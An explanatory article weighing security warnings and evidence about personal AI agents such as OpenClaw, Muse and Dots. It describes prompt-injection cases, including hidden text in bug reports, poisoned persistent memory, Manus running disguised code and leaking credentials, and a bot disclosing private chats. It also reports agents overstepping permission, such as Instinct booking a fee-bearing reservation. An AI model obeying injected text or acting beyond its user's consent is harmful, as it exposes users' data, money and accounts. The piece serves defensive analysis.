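# Security warnings about autonomous personal AI agents: threat models and evidence

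## What personal AI agents are and what counts as evidence of a threat

A personal AI agent is software built on a language model that acts on one person's accounts and devices, often in the background, without the user approving each step. For example, it can sign in to an airline's website and change a booking, whereas a chatbot would only suggest a better flight. To do this, it needs about the same access as a human assistant: the user's mail and calendar, a way to use their passwords, and a payment card.

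Since January 2026, security firms and technology executives have warned that handing these things over is dangerous. The first warnings were about OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Later ones were about products that large companies offer to the public. Some warnings concern a stranger with only an email address, others concern a thief who already controls the user's laptop, and several involve no attacker. The evidence for them also varies in quality.

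### One request, step by step

When a user sends OpenClaw the message "rebook my flight" from a phone, the message passes through several parts, which Wang, Ba and colleagues describe in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). Other agents need parts that do similar jobs. An interface converts the message, whether it comes from WhatsApp, Telegram or a web page, into a common internal format. A gateway checks that the sender is allowed to give the agent instructions and routes the message to the right session. The agent runtime is the program that runs everything after that.

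The runtime assembles a block of text, called the context, and sends it to the language model. The context holds the maker's standing instructions, the user's message, the recent conversation and any relevant notes from earlier sessions. The model returns only text, but the runtime treats text in a certain form as a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for the word "itinerary". The runtime carries out the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. In the flight example, the agent might use the next rounds to open the airline's confirmation email, load the airline's website in a browser, sign in and compare fares. OpenClaw's tools also include the file system and the command line, so a sentence of ordinary English can lead the agent to run a command on the user's computer.

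For a recurring task, the runtime may load a skill, which is an add-on for an agent that contains instructions and sometimes code, often written by a third party. A skill for one airline would describe in plain language which pages to open and in what order, and might include a script. The model receives the skill's instructions the same way it receives the user's message, as text to follow.

In the simplest design, an agent signs in with a password or access key stored in a file it can open. Some makers now hide these credentials from the model. Meta promises this for its personal agent, Muse, in *Introducing Muse* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, OpenAI's agent also signs in with saved passwords that the model never receives. This prevents a misled agent from sending the password to a stranger, but the agent can still do damage inside an account where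 it has already signed in, such as an airline account with a stored card.

An agent may ask for approval before it makes a payment. How much protection this gives depends on the person who answers. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Meta's executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small action start to approve by reflex. A worse problem is that the person may not see what the agent processed. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) tested a coding assistant that worked on bug reports. An attacker could hide text in a report so that the page did not display it to the human reviewer but the assistant still processed it. The developers had reasoned that a user who asked for the analysis consented to whatever followed.

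Once the new booking exists, the runtime may write a note that the user prefers aisle seats and dislikes early departures. Such notes, along with settings, make up the agent's persistent memory, which it keeps between sessions and reads again later. Meta presents this memory as a convenience, since Muse can act on something a person mentioned only once. But an agent can act on a false note just as easily. Wang and colleagues point out that if an attacker gets one into memory, it can shape later tasks long after the email or web page that carried it is gone.

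### Why a stranger's text can pass for an order

A language model receives the airline's email and the user's request as parts of one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Developers add markers to separate the maker's instructions, the user's message and the output of tools, and they train the model to give each part its proper weight. The trained model tends to do this well in familiar cases and less well in strange ones, but no mechanism inside it enforces the behavior. A programmer can force an ordinary database to treat a customer's name as a name, whatever characters it contains, but nobody has an equally dependable method for language models. The markers are also a weak point. Wang and colleagues cite work by Deng and colleagues in which imitation markers blurred the line between the user's instructions and outside material.

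Prompt injection takes advantage of this with text in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and mistakes for an instruction from its user. For example, a user asks for a summary of a page, and the agent follows a hidden request in the page to disclose private information.

If an agent is to be useful, developers cannot train its model to ignore every instruction in outside text. Users give the agent access to their mailbox so that it will act on what the mail contains. If an airline writes "confirm by 6 pm or lose the seat", an agent that ignores the line fails at its job. The agent therefore has to distinguish requests that serve the user from requests that do not, often with little information, and it will sometimes be wrong.

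Sheasha (2026), an engineer and vice-president at Meta, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the company trained Muse's model to be aware of prompt injection but still designed the rest of the system "to assume the agent may be under attack". This concession is evidence that training has not solved the problem, because a company launching a product would have every reason to advertise a solution if it had one. None of this establishes how often attacks succeed, which varies with the model and everything built around it.

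### On the user's machine or in a company's cloud

OpenClaw normally runs on a computer that the user controls. The user, or whoever set it up, chooses which folders and accounts it can reach, decides whether its control page can be reached from the internet, and is responsible for installing updates. Calling this setup "local" is slightly misleading, because the model usually runs elsewhere. OpenClaw can call models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and each call sends the contents of the context to the company that provides the model.

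Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Each user's agent and data are kept on a virtual machine, a separate simulated computer in Meta's data centres, and a program called Sentinel vets what leaves it. Users therefore have no server to misconfigure, and Meta can correct a mistake for everyone centrally. However, a single flaw in Meta's system could affect every user at once, and outsiders cannot inspect all of the system as they could if it were open source.

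Three other hosted agents appeared within weeks of Muse. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok Bot to paying subscribers as an early beta on 11 August 2026. *Introducing Grok Bot* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes agents that share a cloud computer, sign in to the user's tools and remember conversations. Instinct, from a San Francisco start-up, takes instructions by text message or phone call. Its founder, Noah Shinn, presented it publicly on 26 August, but access was still by invitation only, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale*. OpenAI released Dots on 29 September, at first for its more expensive subscriptions. A Dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When it has no task, it looks through the connected apps unprompted, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI restricts it to reading in that mode.

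The distinction between local and hosted agents is not strict. Dots run in OpenAI's cloud, but users can choose to link them to a personal computer. OpenClaw can run on a laptop or a rented server.

### Where an attack can start

A threat model describes what is to be protected, who might attack it, what access they start with, how the attack proceeds and what harm follows. In the flight example, the model might cover an attack on the user's mailbox by anyone who knows the address. The attacker starts out able to send the user an email. That email enters the agent's context and leads the agent to use its ability to send mail. The harm is that the attacker receives the user's private messages.

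Changing one of these items can change the verdict on the whole system. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues ran two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on agents that companies had built, and defined the attacker before each test. For the coding assistant, they considered an outsider who could only read code and file a bug report, and separately an owner with permission to change the code. In the other test, on a platform where customers build their own agents, the attacker was a customer with a legitimate account. The team excluded customers who deliberately build malicious agents, because that would reveal no weakness in the platform.

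The warnings about personal agents assume five starting positions.

An outsider who attacks by giving the agent text to read needs the least access of any attacker. He has no account or password and never touches the user's device. He sends an email or publishes a web page and waits for the agent to read it. Prompt injection usually starts this way. For the attack to work, the agent must find the text, follow its instructions, and be able to do something useful to the attacker.

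An attacker who supplies a malicious add-on has to persuade someone to install it. Once it is installed, the attacker is in a much stronger position, because the agent treats the add-on's instructions as legitimate guidance and may run its code directly. If the code runs, the attack can succeed even if the language model makes no mistakes.

An exposed installation is an agent whose control interface can be reached from the public internet, even if outsiders can't get into it. If the interface has no password, or a flaw lets a visitor bypass the password, the visitor can give the agent orders as the user would, without having to persuade it. This danger mainly affects agents that people install themselves.

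If malware is already on the device, the attacker has compromised it before the agent is involved. The malware could steal passwords saved in the browser even if the user had never installed OpenClaw. An agent makes the theft more rewarding because it can keep access keys, private notes and a record of the user's affairs in one place. Whether this is a weakness of the agent or of the computer is partly a matter of definition, and the warnings are inconsistent about it.

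An agent can also take an unauthorised action, meaning one that its user did not permit, with no outside attacker involved. Jason Yeh, an investor, said that he asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations and that it booked a table with a $200 cancellation fee, according to International Business Times' *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks*. A rule requiring his consent before any booking might have prevented this, but filters against hostile text would not have.

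Real attacks can combine these positions. For instance, a web page might lead an agent to install a skill, so that an outsider who started with no access becomes the supplier of an add-on. A report that names only the final damage therefore omits the attacker's initial access, which is what a defender most needs to know.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

A hypothetical flaw illustrates the differences. Suppose an agent called Valet gives every user a public web page where strangers can leave notes, and it reads the notes and passes the important ones on to the user. Suppose also that a note worded in a certain way causes Valet to send the user's latest emails to whoever left the note.

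Someone could predict this attack by reasoning alone. Valet takes in text from strangers, can open private mail and send messages out, and uses a model that does not reliably distinguish information from instructions. These facts show that such an attack is possible in principle and where to look for it, but not whether Valet's makers have already blocked it.

Suppose a research team sets up a test mailbox and leaves 100 hostile notes for an agent, which sends the team mail in response to 30 of them. This is a laboratory attack with an attack success rate of 30%. That rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their aim, given that they reach the agent. The result holds for the model, wording and settings the team used. It is not a user's chance of losing mail, because the team supplied all the hostile notes itself.

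The team next repeats the attack on the version of Valet that customers receive, with its default settings, and the maker confirms the problem and issues a repair. This establishes a vulnerability in a shipped product, meaning a flaw that could be used in an attack, whether or not anyone has used it. The finding justifies an urgent update, but it doesn't show whether any criminal had noticed the flaw. The tests by Eykholt and colleagues are a real example close to this point on the scale. The researchers found serious weaknesses in software that had gone through company review, and they did so by testing it (in the coding assistant's case, on an isolated copy) rather than by tracing attacks on users.

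A scan of the internet then finds 50,000 Valet pages, 20,000 of them on the version without the repair. This count of exposed systems is a rough upper limit on how many the flaw could affect from outside, because some of the pages will be abandoned trials or have no mailbox behind them. An estimate of 6,000 victims, or 30% of 20,000, would be meaningless, since nobody has yet shown that a hostile note exists outside the laboratory. Counts of flawed add-ons need similar care. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Cisco, the network equipment company, that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available skills had at least one vulnerability, but a vulnerable skill may be the work of a careless author who meant no harm.

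Suppose investigators put up decoy pages and collect 900 hostile notes within a week. That is an observed attack. If the same notes also appear on real users' pages, it is exploitation in the wild, which means that real attackers, rather than researchers running a test, are using a flaw against real users. In either case, attackers know about the flaw and think it worth their time. Neither finding shows that a user lost any mail, because the decoys had none and the attempts on real pages may have failed.

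Confirmed harm is a loss of money, data or access by an identifiable user, established by more than an allegation. For Valet, an example could be a customer whose server records show the mail being sent out and whose bank confirms that the thief used what was in it. One such case would be enough to show that the flaw can hurt people. Yeh's complaint about Instinct nearly meets this standard. He is identifiable and the amount is specific, but International Business Times relays his own account, and he said he expected the company to cover the fee.

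A single case, however well documented, does not show how often harm occurs. Measuring that requires a rate of harm among a known number of users. If 12 of 60,000 active Valet users suffered a confirmed loss over three months, the rate is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A prospective user can weigh that risk and compare it with what people lose to ordinary phishing without an agent. The rate is probably an underestimate, because someone whose mail was copied by a stranger may never find out.

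This order runs from evidence of what could happen to evidence of how often it does, and it fits some of the five starting positions better than others. An unauthorised action has no attacker, so scans and decoys cannot detect it. The evidence has to come from tests of the agent's behaviour, its logs or user complaints. Weak evidence is not always a reason to wait, because only argument and laboratory work are available before a product goes on sale. In early October 2026, Muse was a month old and Dots barely a week old, so the absence of confirmed victims among their users was very little reassurance.

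Rates are the scarcest kind of evidence here, partly because the makers have not supplied the user numbers needed to calculate them. Instinct has not disclosed how many users it has, though Shinn has put its transactions at close to a billion dollars a year. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express, but some of those people will have opened the app once and connected nothing to it. OpenClaw has no central register of users. Wang and colleagues cite its more than 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as a measure of its popularity, but an unknown number of the people who starred the project never installed it.

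## The security firms' warnings and the argument behind them

Security companies began to warn about OpenClaw in late January 2026, when its popularity was growing daily. They wrote mainly for their business customers and feared that employees would connect the agent to company systems without asking. By autumn, experts were giving consumers similar warnings about Muse, Instinct and Dots.

### The warnings

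Writing for Cisco in January, Chang, Narajala and Habler called OpenClaw groundbreaking as a product but "an absolute nightmare" for security. They warned that it can run commands and change files on the user's machine, that it had reportedly leaked passwords and access keys, and that strangers can try to mislead it through connected messaging apps. They also quoted OpenClaw's documentation, where the developers admit that no setup is perfectly secure. The only attack they demonstrated used a malicious skill, so their direct evidence covers only attackers who supply an add-on, and otherwise they assess what OpenClaw's design permits.

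On 29 January, the security company Palo Alto Networks published *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), which describes how three everyday tasks could go wrong. If a user asks for a social media post on a topic, hidden text in a search result might lead the agent to publish confidential data. If the agent summarises the user's Telegram messages, it may trust a stranger's message as much as one from family. If the user installs someone else's skill, instructions hidden in the skill can enter the agent's memory. The company derived these scenarios from OpenClaw's design and did not report testing them. It also overstated the access OpenClaw needs, writing that it must have access to all the files on a system to work as designed. The person who installs it can choose which folders it reaches.

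CrowdStrike, whose software watches for intruders on company computers, was more concerned with what an attacker could do after taking control of an agent. *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (4 February 2026) described a badly configured agent as a potential "AI backdoor". An attacker could send orders directly to an exposed installation or hide them in an email or web page. The attacker would then have the agent's access and could use it to move from one company system to the next.

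Ross McKerchar, chief information security officer of Sophos, another security company, gave the strictest advice. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, he recommended running OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox (an isolated environment that can be deleted afterwards) with no sensitive data in it. He doubted that even experienced organisations could make OpenClaw both safe and useful. But he was fairly calm about the long run, and argued that his profession has always managed systems that nobody can make perfect. For example, no test identifies malware with certainty, yet companies block most of it.

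Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). Gartner analyst Leigh McMullen told a Sydney conference in March that an agent that keeps high-level permissions indefinitely is "one prompt away" from doing something evil for an attacker. Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are one prompt away from ransomware* reported his talk.

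Warnings to consumers that autumn were more divided. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said he would love an agent's help but did not trust Muse or Dots with his email, bank details or health records. He believes the leading companies rushed these products to market. Other experts told CBS News that people could use them with safeguards.

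### The lethal trifecta

Several of these warnings rely on an idea that Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", set out months before OpenClaw existed. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could put in front of the model), and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send data out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and an agent with all three capabilities may fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

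An agent that reads and sends a user's mail has all three capabilities. If the user removes any one of them, the theft can't be completed. However, an agent's means of sending data out can be hard to notice. Willison points out that even a tool that loads an image from a website can pass information to whoever runs the site.

Willison listed 17 cases, dating from April 2023 to June 2025, in products that included ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He attributed such reports mostly to researchers and said that the makers promptly fixed almost all of the problems, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. The cases are therefore good evidence of vulnerabilities in shipped products, but not of confirmed harm. Willison worried most about people who combine tools from different makers, as OpenClaw's users do, because no single company can then block that route. The maker of a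 hosted agent has more control and can vet outgoing data, as Meta's Sentinel program does.

Willison distrusts products that claim to filter out hostile instructions. Their makers often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and about a 90% chance in 45. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this.

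In its January post, Palo Alto Networks added persistent memory as a fourth capability. With memory, a hostile instruction no longer has to work in the session in which the agent reads it. An attacker can split it among several messages that each look harmless. The agent saves the pieces as notes, and they take effect only when it later reads them together or gains a tool that the attack requires. A filter that checks each message on arrival may miss the attack, and the user has little reason to connect the damage with a greeting forwarded a week earlier. The company blamed OpenClaw's design, which stores text from web pages, skills and the user in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each note and no expiry date.

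Memory also weakens one defence against the trifecta. A cautious user might let an agent browse the web in one session and open private mail in another, so that no session combines all three capabilities. If the sessions share a memory, a false note saved while browsing can still reach the session that opens the mail.

Two cases from the autumn of 2026 help show how much the trifecta explains. In the first, Salt Labs, the research team of the security company Salt Security, tested an agent service called Manus. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026), the team emailed a test account that it had linked to Manus. Manus refused when the email plainly told it to run some code, but it ran the code when the researchers disguised it so that Manus had to decode it to read the email. The researchers then obtained the credentials for the account's mail and files. Manus had the same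 capabilities both times, so the trifecta alone does not ensure that an attack succeeds, and the outcome also depends on how the model handles the particular message. But the refusal would not have protected a real user from an attacker who tried again with disguised code.

Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes the other case. Matt Robb, a YouTuber, asked Muse to sell some belongings on Facebook Marketplace, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. He first thought that the agent had acted without permission, but he had selected "allow always" when it asked to share the address. Muse had all three capabilities, since it could read private information, receive messages from strangers and reply to them. But no buyer had planted an instruction, and Muse would have sent the address even if every buyer was honest.

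An agent can also cause harm without sending data out. McKerchar imagines an email that asks an agent to delete files the computer needs to run. Harm in general therefore does not require the trifecta, which Willison applied only to stolen data. In February, Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* replaced the ability to send data out with "the authority to act on a user's behalf". This version covers deleted files and unwanted purchases, but it is less useful as a guide to prevention, because removing all authority to act reduces an agent to a chatbot, while an agent that cannot send data out can still do some work.

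### The argument for urgency

The firms differ in emphasis but make much the same argument. They say that agents have enough access to do serious harm, and that nobody has fixed their central flaw: they do not reliably distinguish information from instructions. Attackers, they say, are exploiting this flaw or soon will, and people are adopting agents faster than anyone can supervise them. They conclude that companies and users should restrict or protect agents now. Each step in this argument needs a different kind of evidence.

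The permissions agents request show how much access they have. In Cisco's *OpenClaw hype risk and my first impression* (2026), an employee who wanted to send OpenClaw requests through Apple's iMessage found that it required access to the whole disk and control of the Messages app, which the employee compared to handing over a master key. Users of hosted agents also give up a lot, including email logins and credit card details, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, said in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes agents productive can also endanger their users. This is the best-supported step in the argument, but it only sets a limit on how bad an incident could be and doesn't show how likely one is.

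Makers keep changing both the models and the filters around them, so researchers need to test current versions, with their defences switched on, to show that the flaw remains unfixed. One successful attack, such as the one on Manus, is enough to show that a particular product is still vulnerable, but researchers need a success rate over many attempts to show how dangerous it is. McKerchar goes further and says it is unclear whether the problem can be solved at all. His doubt is a reason to expect slow progress, but it does not prove that progress is impossible.

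Evidence that attackers are using the flaw has to come from decoys, server records and investigations of real incidents. CrowdStrike reported one example, an instruction to empty users' cryptocurrency wallets, hidden in a public post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. CrowdStrike called this an attempt and named no victim. McKerchar mentions malicious skills that infected real computers with password-stealing software, which is stronger evidence of criminal interest. But a skill can run its own code, so these infections do not show that criminals are succeeding with prompt injection. Lynette Owens of TrendLife, which educates households about AI, told CBS News that prompt injection incidents had increased, but CBS News did not report a figure.

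McMullen said in Sydney that the most capable hacking groups have been slow to adopt generative AI. He was talking about the tools attackers use, so his remark isn't a reason to worry less about agents, because attackers don't need AI to send a misleading email to someone else's agent.

The claim that attackers "soon will" target agents is a forecast, and a few months without victims can't refute it, so it should come with a date and a way to check it. Palo Alto Networks gave a date, predicting that in 2026 attackers would no longer make humans their primary target and would go after agents. Checking this would require counting attacks on agents and attacks on people in the same way, and the company did not offer such a count.

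The final premise is that adoption outruns oversight. Testing it requires measuring how many people actively use agents and how well those agents are supervised. As evidence of adoption, the firms mostly cited GitHub stars. Palo Alto Networks reported more than 85,000 for OpenClaw at the end of January, and CrowdStrike reported more than 150,000 a few days later. These counts show a surge of interest but don't measure active use. On oversight, Gartner found that only 13% of organisations think they have adequate rules for governing agents, according to Express Computer's *Gartner flags rising AI agent sprawl, outlines six-step governance framework*. That figure reflects the organisations' own assessments and covers business agents in general.

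Even if all these premises are true, they don't settle whether to ban an agent, limit it or buy something to protect it. That also depends on whether the proposed measure works and whether its drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents. Gartner's own advice shows how difficult the choice is. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, the firm recommended that companies block browsers with built-in agents until the technology matures. In April, its analyst Max Goss warned that restricting AI can backfire, because employees turn to unapproved tools that are harder to monitor. By May, according to ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*, Gartner was recommending different controls for different levels of autonomy. These ranged from little more than limited access and a log for an agent that only reads a few documents to constant monitoring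 and a quick way to undo actions for an agent that acts alone.

The argument also leaves out what users gain. Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm, told CBS News that his agents searched his Gmail inbox and within ten minutes found subscriptions he was paying for but not using. He knows the agents can see sensitive family matters in his inbox, and he thinks the benefit is worth the risk. He may be underestimating the risk, but showing that he is wrong would require weighing it against the benefit.

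### Agents as insiders

In computer security, an insider threat is someone with legitimate access who harms the organisation that granted it. The person may be malicious or careless, or a criminal may have taken over their account. Wendi Whitmore, the chief security intelligence officer of Palo Alto Networks, applied this idea to AI agents in her introduction to the company's *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, a set of forecasts for 2026. She wrote that an insider threat can take the form of a rogue agent that acts too fast for people to intervene. The forecasts describe an agent as a tireless digital employee that everyone implicitly trusts. But Whitmore also said, in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Predictions for Autonomous AI* (2025), that the greatest opportunity in AI belongs to defenders.

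She had in mind agents that companies deploy themselves, but the comparison also applies to a personal agent once an employee connects it to a work account. Like an employee, the agent signs in with valid credentials, so a password check cannot stop it. Monitoring its behaviour may not help much either. McMullen gave the example of an agent asked to find files untouched for six months, upload them to the cloud and encrypt the copies left behind. This is a normal way to save space, but ransomware does the same thing. The sensible precautions are those companies already take with staff: granting each agent only the access its job requires, keeping a record of what it does and being able to revoke its access quickly.

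The comparison with human insiders is misleading about motive. Human insiders may steal because they are in debt or resent their employer. Companies can watch for such signs and deter people with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, but neither approach works on an agent. Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School told CBS News that guilt or shame can stop a person from betraying someone's trust, but that an agent has no guilt. Recruiting a human insider is also slow and risky for a criminal, since the person may report the approach. A criminal may only need to send an email to mislead an agent, and the agent may carry on with its normal work afterwards.

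John Scimone, the chief security officer of the computer maker Dell, rejects the suggestion that agents are malicious. In May 2026, he told The Indian Express that they are built to help companies but are "relentless" in pursuing the goals they receive, which can have unintended consequences. He thinks companies can deploy them safely if they build in security from the start, and can even become more secure than they were with older systems. He based this on the experience of Dell and its customers but gave no figures.

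"Confused deputy", an older term from computer security, fits prompt injection better than "insider" does. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into misusing it by someone who lacks that authority. The journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2026), quotes a security blog that used the term for a compromise of Cline, a coding assistant. Developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and the compromised assistant passed that authority to another agent they had never approved. The term draws attention to how the deputy decides whose orders to follow, but it doesn't cover the agents that worry Scimone, which can overreach when nobody has tricked them.

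### What the firms sell

All of the companies that issued these warnings or reassurances have something to sell.

| Firm | Position on agents | Related products and services |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | OpenClaw is a security "nightmare" | AI Defense, a security product; Skill Scanner, a free tool that can draw on it |
| Palo Alto Networks | Agents are a potential insider threat | Security platforms for companies that use AI |
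| CrowdStrike | A misconfigured agent can become a backdoor | Falcon, which can find OpenClaw, remove it and screen the messages it receives |
| Sophos | Run OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox | A monitoring service that has searched customers' systems for OpenClaw, and software that detects it |
| Gartner | OpenClaw's risks are "unacceptable" | Research, advice and conferences |
| Dell | Companies can deploy agents securely | Computers and data-centre equipment |

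The security firms often promoted their own products alongside their warnings. Chang and colleagues wrote that OpenClaw's rapid rise was a perfect opportunity to announce Skill Scanner. In March, Cisco followed this with *I run OpenClaw at home — that’s exactly why we built DefenseClaw* (2026), which presents a free set of controls for the agent the company had called a nightmare two months earlier. Much of CrowdStrike's post is a guide to its own software. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks' January post ends by recommending a guide from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation.

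These interests don't all favour a ban. A company that protects agents needs customers who use them, so its ideal customer is worried about agents but adopts them anyway. The security vendor Adversa AI more or less takes this position in *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, which recommends "a security strategy, not a ban". Dell has a similar reason to be reassuring, since it sells the machines on which companies run AI, and Scimone was speaking at Dell's trade event.

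The firms' commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, and some claims are easier to check than others. CrowdStrike set up an OpenClaw bot to answer newcomers' questions on a test server of the chat service Discord. A single message in a public channel made the bot reveal the moderators' private conversation. OpenClaw is free and open source, so other researchers can test whether it behaves this way. CrowdStrike then switched on its own filter, which blocked the same message. This shows the filter can stop an attack CrowdStrike chose, but not how many other attacks it would miss or how many harmless messages it would block.

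Palo Alto Networks made the much bolder prediction that companies would need an "AI firewall", which it described as the only thing that could stop attacks that move at machine speed. Willison's approach is a cheaper alternative, at least for preventing data theft, because an agent that can't send anything out can't leak the user's mail, however fast the attack is.

University researchers, who have less to gain from selling security software, agree with the vendors on many points. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, said of AI agents that "we don't understand why they do what they do". In NYU's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress*, he added that security researchers struggle to keep up because AI companies have engineers working around the clock on new features. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security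 and Emerging Technology, told Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that more access makes agents both more interesting and more dangerous. He suggested that the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw.

Cappos and Shea-Blymyer's agreement with the firms makes it less likely that the firms invented the danger, but it isn't a separate observation of harm, because they were also reasoning mainly from how agents work. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks both used Willison's trifecta, and McKerchar took his figure for exposed installations from other people's research. Treating each warning as new evidence would therefore count some of the same evidence several times.

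Some academics are also vendors. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, founded the security company Gray Swan AI. He told CBS News that he gives his own agents a fair amount of autonomy and monitors them with tools his company builds.

Shea-Blymyer differed from the vendors mainly in his view of what should happen next. He described the security problems as fairly classic, such as users granting more permission than they realise. He was glad that hobbyists were trying OpenClaw first, because researchers would learn a lot from them before any large company depended on such a system. Ben Seri of the security vendor Zafran, whom Goldman interviewed for the same article, compared using OpenClaw to handling highly explosive material in a chemistry lab. The experimenting was left mostly to hobbyists for only a short time. Meta released Muse to the American public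 less than seven months after the article appeared.

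## Exposed OpenClaw installations and its published software flaws

In his warning for Sophos, McKerchar cited research suggesting that more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed on the internet. The figure matches a count by Bitsight, a company that rates other organisations' security. Bitsight researcher João Cruz reported more than 30,000 distinct installations between 27 January and 8 February 2026 in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Bitsight did not try to enter any of them, so its count doesn't show how many a stranger could have entered.

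### How a scan finds an installation

A server on the internet has an address, and its programs accept connections at numbered ports. OpenClaw's control page uses port 18789 unless the owner changes it. A scanner tries that port at every public address and checks any reply for signs of OpenClaw, such as the page title, the icon or the name on the security certificate. Bitsight ran a scan like this every day, and each one took a few hours.

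*OpenClaw in the Wild*, from Censys, which keeps a searchable index of systems on the internet, reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched only for page titles associated with the project's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed any page that already had the name OpenClaw. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, reported over 17,500 a few days later. The ratings company SecurityScorecard then found 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

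The number of OpenClaw installations was changing as people installed it daily, and these firms also counted different things. Censys reported a single day, while Bitsight added up 13 days of scans. Someone who deleted a rented server during that period and set up another at a new address could appear twice in Bitsight's total. SecurityScorecard counted more installations than addresses, so its total depends on which figure is used. All the firms would miss an installation whose owner reached it only through a private network.

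Some of the installations were probably decoys. Cruz quotes a team that set one up and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers sent prompt injections, but the more skilled ones ignored the language model and tried to bypass the login, using commands that suggested they had read OpenClaw's source code. These probes are good evidence that attackers were looking for exposed installations. A scanner could also mistake such a decoy for somebody's assistant, and neither Cruz nor Censys estimated how often that happened.

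Later counts are harder to reconcile. longform.social compares a SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 from February with a Censys figure of 63,070 for 31 March and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%, but the two firms used different methods, so comparing their figures can't establish a fall. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a report of more than 500,000 exposed installations in late March, about eight times the Censys figure for the same period. In *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*, an April discussion on the forum Hacker News, one reader used 500,000 as the number of all running installations, of which 135,000 were open. If that is right, the 500,000 figure doesn't measure exposure. Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, an undated live tracker, implies a total of about 54,500.

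| Count | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Pages with either of two older titles | 21,639 |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Published 3 February | Internet-facing control pages | Over 17,500 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations on the usual port, added up over the period | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | February | Installations, at 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
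| Censys, in longform.social | 31 March | Live installations | 63,070 |

Even the lower figures show that tens of thousands of people or companies put a control page where strangers could find it. No more precise estimate is available. Cruz found that a map widely shared at the time as showing OpenClaw installations actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### How many a stranger could have entered

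OpenClaw installed directly on a computer normally accepts connections only from that computer. Owners who want to reach their agent from anywhere often rent a server and open the control page to the internet. OpenClaw then requires a password or access token, although Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a". Most of the exposed pages Censys found still required a token.

Installations commonly ended up with no effective login in two ways. Versions from before OpenClaw's final name change let owners turn authentication off. Owners could also run a reverse proxy, a program that relays visitors' connections to OpenClaw, on the same machine. Every visitor then appeared to be connecting from that machine, so OpenClaw let them in.

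Nobody has published a measurement of how many of the tens of thousands were open in this way. The closest thing is a January inspection by the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who found eight installations with no authentication, 47 with working authentication, and others in between. His sample is too small and too early to scale up to Bitsight's total. An open installation could be a serious risk. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages that month and obtained passwords and keys for connected applications. The researcher also gained full control of the container, the walled-off environment in which the agent ran, by giving the agent instructions through its chat page.

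Other writers left out the distinction between finding an installation's page and gaining access through it. The University of Hong Kong's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* described more than 900 installations as unauthenticated. TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem* stated that over 30,000 had "no authentication at all", but Bitsight had not measured whether installations required authentication.

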